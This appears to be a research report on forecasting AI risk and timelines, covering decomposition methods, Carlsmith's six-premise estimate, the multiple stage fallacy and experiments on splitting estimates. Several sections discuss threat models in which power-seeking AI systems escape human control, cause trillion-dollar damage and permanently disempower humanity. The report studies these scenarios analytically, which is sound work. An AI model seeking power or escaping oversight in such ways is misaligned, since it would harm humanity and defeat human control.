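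These forecasts could be checked within three months. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in August, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. If METR's estimate is roughly right, the forecasts on which all three methods agreed were too slow.

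METR's eight-parameter model, a smaller one from another organisation, would not have provided a warning either. At the midpoint of its ranges, it implies that automation makes software progress only about 1.2 times as fast by the end of 2026. It is less independent than it looks, because Kwa took some inputs from other timelines models.

The AI Futures Project responded by adding more methods, including a straight-line projection of research taste, a projection of Anthropic's own figures on automation, and a version of the full model that keeps only the simulations matching METR's estimate. Their medians for a Superhuman AI Researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, and all the authors now expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. This agreement has the same weakness as the last one, because several of the methods rely on what Anthropic reports about itself, and Lifland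 and colleagues say the METR report was the biggest single influence on their change of mind.

Filtering the simulations was still sensible, because it used evidence to choose which versions of the model to keep. The workshop paper recommends a related technique, Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters use to give more weight to models that have predicted well. Forecasters can do this because they can check their models against the weather every day. Someone combining models of AI catastrophe has almost no record to use, so the weights are mostly opinions. In April the AI Futures Project called time horizons the best single piece of evidence, but by August it preferred uplift. Another problem is that the filtered model's February 2027 date comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the August settings.

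Every additional model also needs its own audit. A reviewer must also check the weights given to each model, since changing them can change the forecast even when the inputs stay the same. When models disagree, someone has to find out whether they differ in their data, their structure or their definition of the harm. An AI system checked Kwa's variants but no second person did, even though they were short enough to fit in a blog post.

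Jackson and colleagues suggest saving work by building models from shared parts, such as a standard list of the steps in an attack. Reviewers could then check each part once and compare models more easily. But a mistake in a shared part would appear in every model that used it, and the models' agreement would make the mistake harder to notice. Separate teams with their own experts and data would provide better confirmation, but would take much more work. Most of the specialists SaferAI approached did not take part, and a second team would be looking for its experts among the same people.

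## What splitting does to the estimate

Estimating a risk directly and multiplying the probabilities of seven steps should give the same answer if every number is right. But people supply most of the numbers in these models, and their answers depend on how the question is divided. The same person can reach a low estimate of a risk by listing the steps it requires and a high one by listing the ways it could happen.

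### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will escape human control and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry out those plans. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

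| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
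| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's future potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains most of these numbers. He doubts the second premise mainly because collections of specialised tools might do the work without any system that plans. On the third, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the loss of all human control.

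He did not put much weight on the total. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the premises in the notes announcing the change, so a reader can't tell which of his beliefs had changed. Small changes could have been enough, because multiplying each of the first five probabilities by 1.15, which turns 65% into 75% and 40% into 46%, doubles the product.

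The split lets readers put in their own numbers, as Carlsmith invites them to. Someone who is now certain that the first two premises are true can set both to 100% and get an overall estimate of 9.9%, provided the other four numbers still hold.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued that estimates built this way tend to come out too low, an error he called the multiple stage fallacy. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's estimates, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

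One of the three habits Yudkowsky blamed is failing to update on the earlier stages. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster believed at the start, so the forecaster should raise the estimated chance of winning the fifth. Yudkowsky thinks people who know this still don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

A forecaster may also treat an optional stage as a required one. For example, Silver's sixth stage was a struggle at the party's convention. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an explanatory website, points out that Trump avoided this stage by collecting enough delegates beforehand.

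The remaining habit is a reluctance to give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose the true chance of an event is 80%, and a forecaster who has read about overconfidence never gives any step more than 90%:

| Number of steps | Average each step needs for a total of 80% | Highest total the forecaster can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 73% |
| 6 | 96% | 53% |
| 12 | 98% | 28% |
| 24 | 99% | 8% |

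With enough steps, this forecaster will judge almost any outcome unlikely. Yudkowsky adds that someone who wants a low estimate will be tempted to list more steps.

The Silver example is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky allows that a low probability might have been reasonable in 2015, and one surprising result can't show that 2% was wrong. The March comparison is more informative, but by then the markets had seen how Trump won the first four stages, whereas Silver's 50% was supposed to be an average over all the ways he could have won them.

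Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, applied the charge to AI. Carlsmith had also written a version of his argument with only three premises: that such systems become feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build, and that the unsafe ones cause a catastrophe. Soares gave these 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because he had not fully corrected for the fallacy and partly because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false.

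Carlsmith's own numbers for the three premises were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The two estimates have the same three parts but differ by a factor of 17, so the number of parts can't explain the gap. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the gap comes from the last premise.

### The reply

The multiplication itself is correct. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

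This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however closely the events are connected. A forecaster can go wrong only by choosing the wrong events or giving them the wrong probabilities.

Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) after Yudkowsky called one of his estimates "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had listed what could go wrong with cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He replied that he had estimated the probability of each failure assuming that none of the earlier ones had happened. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He saw only one likely route to revival, so he did not think he had left out important alternatives. He also rejected the suggestion that he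 was looking for a low answer, since he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough.

Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprises and take them all in. One reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example from Kaufman's list, which implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and stay frozen successfully. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later failures less likely too. Making that adjustment for about 30 steps is daunting.

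Kaufman also pointed to businesses, which routinely estimate the share of visitors who will become customers by multiplying the rates at which people pass each stage of a sale. He says this works much better than guessing the final rate. But a business can count thousands of people at every stage, and the people counted at the third stage have already passed the first two, so each measured rate is already conditional on the earlier stages. Nobody can similarly measure how often Carlsmith's fourth premise holds in worlds where the first three came true.

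Carlsmith replied to the charge that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. His three-premise version was partly a test of whether extra premises had lowered his estimate. If they had, the shorter version should have produced a higher estimate, but it produced a slightly lower one, 4.6% instead of 5.1%. This is weak evidence, because he had grown used to the six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent. He accepts that his total is a lower bound, since someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity or release one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

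A panel of superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, later estimated the same six premises. Their 2023 medians were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their median for the whole argument was 1%, five times higher. Yudkowsky would predict a gap in this direction, but it may have nothing to do with the fallacy, because the product of the medians can differ from the median overall estimate even when every forecaster is consistent.

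The panel's answers are better evidence that splitting is useful, because they show disagreements that can't be seen by comparing only the superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% with Carlsmith's 5%. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, against Carlsmith's 21%, but gave the last three only 0.5%, against his 25%. Part of the difference over the last three is ethical, because the sixth premise is about how bad it would be for AI systems to take over.

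### Why a list of alternatives pushes the total up

Splitting can also make a risk look larger. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind, so the event seems more likely. If people judge each possibility separately, their estimates tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Researchers call this the unpacking effect.

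An analyst might put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar AI-enabled attack at 5%. If asked separately about ransomware, fraud, attacks on power grids, theft of secrets and everything else, the same analyst might give 2% to each, for a total of 10%. Each 2% looks modest, but the total is double the first estimate even though nothing about the world has changed.

The way a list is divided matters too. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people start from equal shares for all the categories in front of them and don't move far enough away. Suppose an assessor's answer is one quarter equal shares and three quarters the right value, and that the right value for a catastrophe is 10%:

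| Categories on the form | Answer for catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe, and five kinds of safe outcome | 12% |
| Catastrophe, and no catastrophe | 20% |
| Five kinds of catastrophe, and no catastrophe | 28% |

The weights are invented, but they show how whoever designs the form can more than double the answer without giving anyone new evidence.

The unpacking effect and Yudkowsky's third habit are closely related, because every required step is also a way to fail. Someone who gives each of six steps an 80% chance of success also gives each a 20% chance of failure. Kaufman's first cryonics estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He later gave these problems a much lower probability, though Yudkowsky still considered the method a trick.

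Whether splitting raises or lowers the estimate therefore depends on which outcome the modeller splits. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 26%, but if avoiding one requires six such things, the risk is 74%. Soares thinks AI is closer to the second case, in which survival needs many conditions. To check for this effect, Carlsmith restated his premises in positive terms and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, but he produced nearly all the new numbers by subtracting the old ones from 100%. A more demanding check would be to have different people list the requirements for catastrophe and the requirements for safety, and see whether the two resulting probabilities add up to about 100%.

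Alternatives can also overlap, so adding their probabilities can count some disasters more than once. If five kinds of attack each have a 10% chance, the probabilities add up to 50%. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is 41%. If a single breakthrough would make all five happen, and none would happen without it, the chance is only 10%.

### What happens with a range on every premise

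Most modellers give ranges instead of single numbers, and using ranges can make a risk look much smaller when the model has many steps. A health economist asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises, modified to assume that someone would build AGI and to set no deadline for the catastrophe. Without ranges, their answers implied a risk of 18.7%. The economist then ran 5,000 simulations, each taking the answer to each question from a randomly chosen respondent. The geometric mean of the resulting odds was equivalent to a risk of 1.6%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave 50% or more. The economist concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

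A smaller example shows where the low number comes from. Suppose each of six premises is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, independently of the others. The average for each is 60%, so the chance that all six are true is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. But the median simulation has three low values and three high ones, which multiply to 2%. About two thirds of the simulations give 2% or less, and one in 64 has six high values and gives 53%.

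Both 2% and 4.7% are correct. The 2% is the median, which describes a typical simulation. Someone betting on whether the catastrophe will happen needs the average, 4.7%, because it includes the rare simulations with a very high risk. Putting independent ranges around the premises doesn't change that average. The economist's 1.6% is therefore not a reason to think the overall chance is 1.6%, and the simple average of those simulations was roughly 15%.

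The low median also depends on which outcome the modeller splits into premises. If the same six premises were requirements for safety, the median simulation would give a 98% risk of catastrophe, and the average would be 95%.

Drawing each answer from a different person also removes the correlations between one person's answers. People who think AI systems will be hard to make safe often also think they will be hard to stop, and a small, noisy sample of Carlsmith's reviewers showed signs of this. In the example above, if the probabilities of all six premises are high together or low together, the average risk rises from 4.7% to 27%, although each probability still averages 60%. The economist acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to such correlations.

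### Steps that share a cause

The same arithmetic applies to the invented cyberattack from the start of this report, which had seven steps with a 0.8 chance each and a 0.21 chance of overall success. Suppose now that everything depends on whether the target has a competent security team. Half of targets don't, and each step there succeeds 95% of the time. The other half do, and each step succeeds 65% of the time. The average for any step is still 80%, but the chance of completing all seven is

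(0.95⁷ + 0.65⁷) ÷ 2 = 0.37

The yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack rises from 2.1% to 3.7%.

The chain rule gives the same 0.37 if the analyst updates after each step. An attacker who has got through one step is more likely to be facing a weak target, so the next step is more likely to succeed:

| Step | Chance that the target is weak, given success so far | Chance that this step succeeds |
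|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 59% | 83% |
| 3 | 68% | 85% |
| 4 | 76% | 88% |
| 5 | 82% | 90% |
| 6 | 87% | 91% |
| 7 | 91% | 92% |

Yudkowsky thinks people fail to make this adjustment. It is easy with a formula and a known cause, but an expert working by intuition must realise that 92% is the right answer for a step that succeeds 80% of the time on average. If the analyst's seven 0.8s already allowed for success at the earlier steps, the original 0.21 needs no adjustment.

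Early success can also make later steps harder, for example by alerting the defenders. Carlsmith expects something similar with AI, because serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements that would make it harder for those failures to grow into a catastrophe. If we know only that each of seven steps succeeds 80% of the time on average, and not how the steps are connected, the chance that all seven succeed could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

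People can disagree about how the steps are connected as much as about the steps themselves. Soares expects AI capabilities to arrive in jumps, because a nearly finished design for a dangerous machine has little of the effect of a finished one. On that view, an AI system able to cause a trillion dollars of damage may already be able to defeat humanity, and Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises describe almost a single event. Carlsmith replied that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved over decades. If AI improves similarly, many damaging failures could happen before any system could take over, and the two premises should stay separate.

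### How dependence widens the range

Risk models also multiply parameters such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and there shared causes mainly affect how uncertain the result is. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that might be connected. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume, usually without justification, that all the parameters are independent. They consider the work needed to model the connections well a strong practical argument for using fewer parameters.

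A standard formula shows how much the assumption matters. Let s be the standard deviation of each factor's logarithm, and let r be the correlation between the logarithms of any two factors. The variance of the logarithm of the product is

n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, each uncertain by a factor of two. That means there are about two chances in three that the true value lies between half and double the best guess. The result is then uncertain by these factors:

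| Correlation between factors | Uncertainty of the result |
|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 9 |
| 0.1 | factor of 20 |
| 0.25 | factor of 52 |
| 0.5 | factor of 170 |
| 1 | factor of 1,024 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which few experts could distinguish from zero, more than doubles the factor. A model that wrongly assumes independence therefore gives a range that is much too narrow, and adding more factors makes this worse.

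The average result also changes. If the ten factors are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the average is 11 times the product of the best guesses. Positive correlation between the factors widens the gap. A modeller who reports that product as the expected damage will badly understate it.

### When splitting narrows the range

A split gives a narrower range than a direct estimate only if the parts are known well enough to make up for their number. Suppose an expert can judge the total damage directly to within a factor of ten. To do better, the model has to know each part to within these factors:

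| Number of parts | If the parts are independent | If the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Four independent parts are a fairly easy case, since an analyst with good records may well know the number of attacks, the success rate and the typical loss to within a factor of three. Ten correlated parts are much harder, because the analyst would need to know each to within about 40%.

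Splitting can also make the range look narrower than it is. Suppose the expert who was sure of the total only to within a factor of ten divides it into ten parts and, without looking anything up, says that each is known to within a factor of 1.5. If the model treats the parts as independent, the result appears to be known to within a factor of 3.6. If the parts actually have a correlation of 0.5, the result is known only to within a factor of about 20, which is worse than the direct estimate.

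Splitting therefore works best when each part is estimated from separate evidence. If the number of attacks comes from incident reports and the losses come from insurance claims, an error in one won't necessarily appear in the other. But SaferAI's experts judged many steps of the ransomware attack from the same benchmark, so a mistake about what it measures could skew all of those estimates in the same direction.

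## Whether splitting improves accuracy and calibration

Arithmetic can show when splitting should help, but it takes experiments to find out whether people estimate better when they do it. These experiments measure accuracy, calibration and consistency, and a method can improve one without improving the others. Accuracy is how close an estimate is to the truth. Calibration is how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Consistency is whether someone's answers fit together, for example whether the chances they give that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%.

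### Almanac questions

For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. They randomly assigned people either to estimate a quantity directly or to estimate its parts, which the researchers then combined. They measured accuracy with an error ratio, which is 2 for an estimate that is double or half the right answer.

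| Quantity | Right answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
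| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted the gain for large, uncertain quantities, because people have little feel for very large numbers and tend to guess too low. They describe the typical gain as about 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median gain of about fourfold.

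The evidence that splitting does harm is weaker. Splitting did significantly worse on only one question, about Argentine immigrants. People were as uncertain about each part of that question as about the whole. Their median estimate of one part, the US population, was wrong by a factor of two, but an analyst would have looked that number up.

The same paper reanalyses two earlier studies. Splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99 to 3 for six large and uncertain quantities in a 1988 study, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five quantities that were more ordinary. A footnote gives an example of how badly people judge large numbers. Armstrong's 1975 paper had reported that a radio station received 66.5 billion cards about chewing gum, instead of 66.5 million, and other papers repeated the error.

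Splitting improved calibration much less. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. Those who split expected 33%, and 9% were. Those who split were overconfident by 24 percentage points rather than 28, but only because they were less confident.

Agreement between people was also a poor guide to accuracy. On car accidents, the upper quartile of the direct estimates was about 15 times the lower quartile, compared with about 50 times for the estimates made by splitting. Yet the direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and the split estimates by a factor of only 1.9.

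Two other studies, both from 1993, asked people for whole probability distributions, which are closer to the ranges that risk models use. Hora, Dodd and Hora found splitting more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's yearly sales in Hawaii, according to MacGregor and Armstrong. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin gave their participants the US population, and the participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong's participants felt they knew less when they split a problem, but they were asked only about the whole problem, and the researchers later thought they should have asked about each part.

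### Splitting probabilities

Models of AI catastrophe mostly split probabilities, and the results for these are mixed. The encouraging ones come from *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), which reports two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general knowledge questions. The students estimated the chance that a statement A was true, either directly or through a related statement B:

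P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

Suppose a student gives B a 60% chance, and gives A a 90% chance if B is true and 60% if it is false. The formula then gives A a 78% chance (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6). In the experiments, estimates calculated this way were more accurate than direct estimates, and they varied less when students repeated the questionnaire.

The method appears to work because it averages the two conditional answers. The result always lies between them, so it is less extreme than many direct guesses, and random errors partly cancel. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a general formula for how random error in the result depends on the parts. In the example above, if each of the three answers is typically off by 10 points at random, the result is off by about 8. But the benefit can disappear when B almost determines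 whether A happens. If B has a 50% chance and A has a 95% chance with B and 5% without it, the same 10-point errors typically put the result off by about 11 points, which is worse than a direct estimate of A with a 10-point error.

A model like Carlsmith's multiplies the probabilities of a chain of required steps instead of averaging over two cases. The product is never higher than the lowest probability in the chain, so multiplying makes a small estimate more extreme, and part of the benefit found in the 1996 experiments doesn't carry over.

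Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration*, tested a form of splitting much closer to a chain. Their 36 participants forecast real events, including compound ones that required more than one thing to happen. The researchers compared direct forecasts of the compound events with forecasts calculated from the participants' separate and conditional probabilities. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated, and no better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. Participants were also about as good at forecasting compound events as simple ones, so compound events posed little extra difficulty that splitting could remove.

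People's consistency was not closely related to how well they forecast, though Wright and colleagues had expected more consistent people to forecast better. The study was small and its participants were untrained. Still, it is the only one of these older experiments that used both real forecasts and combined probabilities, and it found no gain from splitting.

### How far almanac questions resemble a catastrophe

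MacGregor and Armstrong think very small numbers may cause the same trouble as very large ones. Their example is the chance that a person in the US will die of botulism next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. Carlsmith's 5% is not extreme, but SaferAI's estimate of $103 million in yearly ransomware damage has nine digits. The number of criminal groups and the loss per attack are probably easier to judge than that total, so the almanac results somewhat support splitting it.

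The experiments with almanac questions support Carlsmith's kind of split much less. Those questions had parts that ordinary people knew something about, and the researchers who chose the parts knew how they combined. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how often AI systems that seek power will cause a trillion dollars of damage, and Carlsmith's list of premises may itself be wrong.

Before splitting a quantity, a modelling team could use the test that MacGregor and Armstrong recommend. The team would ask about 20 people for the total and for each part, and compare how widely the answers vary. If the answers vary less for the total than for the parts and the combined result, the team should use the direct estimate. The test takes much less effort than asking each expert for 200 numbers, but the car accident question shows that it can give the wrong answer.

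### AI forecasters and sub-questions

Recent experiments use AI systems, which can answer far more questions than human volunteers. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and tested splitting on a subset of them. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Because 29% of the events happened, forecasting 29% for every question would score about 0.21.

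Forecasts scored 0.132 with sub-questions and 0.141 without them, a useful improvement. On the full set of questions, replacing GPT-5 with the newer Gemini 3 Pro as forecaster improved the score from 0.149 to 0.134.

Splitting itself may not explain the gain, because answering the sub-questions involved more research, done two days later when more news was available. The system also normally gives one overall probability after reading its research. The result is therefore better evidence for investigating the parts of a question than for multiplying their probabilities.

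Splitting may have reduced accuracy in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), which tested many prompts on 100 questions with three older AI systems. Accuracy fell with a prompt that was written by a superforecaster and relied on conditional odds ratios. This could be chance, because the statistical test did not correct for the number of prompts. The use of odds, rather than the splitting, could also be to blame, since 29 of Wright and colleagues' 36 participants were better calibrated with probabilities than with odds.

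Splitting can also fail because the forecaster chooses parts that don't matter. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to name in advance the sub-questions on which their forecasts would disagree. The systems then made about 30 forecasts for each of 15 world events and nine for each of 59 basketball games. The researchers compared the sub-questions named in advance with those on which the forecasts actually disagreed. The two lists matched less often than they would have if shuffled at random. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one sub-question named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive, but one actual source of disagreement was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

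The AI systems had read every report the forecasts drew on, so lack of information can't explain the basketball result. But a question on which the forecasts disagree may not be one that decides the game. Reber and colleagues cite another test, CruxBench, which scores a sub-question by how far its answer moves a prediction market. The best AI system scored 0.016 bits, while a baseline using randomly chosen times scored 0.007. If human modellers are similarly bad at picking sub-questions that matter, they have reason to include many parameters and find out afterwards which ones mattered, as the AI Futures Project did.

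AI experiments also show that a large gain in consistency can come with only a small gain in accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a test in which a specially trained AI system worked from ten separate runs of the same question. The chances of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and violations of this rule fell by 72% on a squared scale. The Brier score improved by only 9%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

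### When a more complicated curve does better

Added complexity can improve predictions when there is enough data to support it. METR's usual method for estimating time horizons assumes that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed this relationship to curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

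The bent line, though more complicated, also gave better predictions for results that Fithian had left out when fitting it, which is the standard test for overfitting. But Fithian had 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, or up to 5,928 pairs of system and task. The AI Futures Model's doubling difficulty growth factor also bends a trend, but its effect is largest at horizons of months and years, where there is almost no data to check it.

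### The record of timelines models

Some of the forecasts in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report can now be checked. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quoted a retrospective which found that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a related model, had been close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But they had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one. Giving algorithms their own parameter didn't prevent the mistake, but it allowed the retrospective to identify it and trace Cotra's figure mainly to one paper.

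The simplest forecast, which extends the past trend, was also too slow. METR's original time horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), put the horizon at about 50 minutes in March 2025 and the doubling time at about seven months. Extending that trend by 20 months gives six hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about 4.5. This comparison is rough because METR had switched to new and harder tasks.

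The doubling time of METR’s time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

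The AI 2027 scenario's more detailed model did better than the seven-month line. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared METR's 80% horizons with a central run of that model and found them growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace. But the graph they originally published contained an error, and the horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown there. The model's extra detail also may not be why it did better. Growth from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is five doublings, so a straight line with a doubling time of four months would have been about right too.

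Their other grades were mixed:

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of the first $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Grading their own predictions, the forecasters judged that events overall were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. The estimate depends heavily on the method of averaging. In February, averages across categories gave 58% to 66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%.

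A survey of forecasters gives a rough comparison with direct estimates. Its respondents also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%. They did worse on revenue, underestimating the combined total of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. This is too little evidence to conclude that the scenario's detail made its forecasts more accurate.

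### How the medians moved

The AI Futures Project's median dates for an Automated Coder moved steadily earlier during 2026:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecast changed again in November. It now puts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

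If a forecast takes account of all the evidence, the next revision should be about as likely to move the date later as earlier. Three revisions in a row to earlier dates would happen by chance one time in eight, which is not strong evidence of bias. In 2025, the project's rebuilt model had also moved its dates later by years. Lifland's adjustments show how quickly the evidence changed. The model behind AI 2027 had predicted full coding automation in December 2028, and he had chosen 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later he expected an even more capable AI system in 2027.

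A simple calculation reproduces most of the April change. Kokotajlo had reduced the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. From January 2026 to late 2029 is about 46 months, or 8.4 doublings at the old rate. The lower requirement removes 1.6 of these, and the remaining 6.8 take 27 months at the new rate. That gives April 2028, close to his published date of mid 2028. The match is partly luck, because his settings also make later doublings easier. But it suggests that two numbers account for most of the revision, and a small model would have needed both.

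### Whether the record favours either side

At the start of 2026, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was early 2032. METR's eight-parameter model gave late 2032 for a similar level of automation. If the November forecasts are right, both were about five years too late. Both models also failed to predict METR's estimate of AI's effect on progress.

That estimate is uncertain, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, which is the low end of METR's range, AI's effect would be about 1.2-fold instead of 1.7-fold, and the August forecasts would look much less mistaken.

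In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks forecasters are reacting too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings, but he considers computing power for experiments a likely cause of the acceleration. He also points out that we can't infer from faster AI research whether a system that excels at research will soon excel at everything else.

The choice of measure can change which forecast looks better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with the length of tasks that AI systems complete inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, an extrapolation of METR's trend gave horizons 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, while the AI 2027 scenario's horizons were more than 110 times both. Both forecasts were much too fast on this measure, and the detailed one was worse. On METR's own tasks, however, the detailed model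 was nearly right and the seven-month line was too slow.

Direct estimates have been wrong too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. So these results don't show that people would have done better by estimating directly instead of splitting the question.

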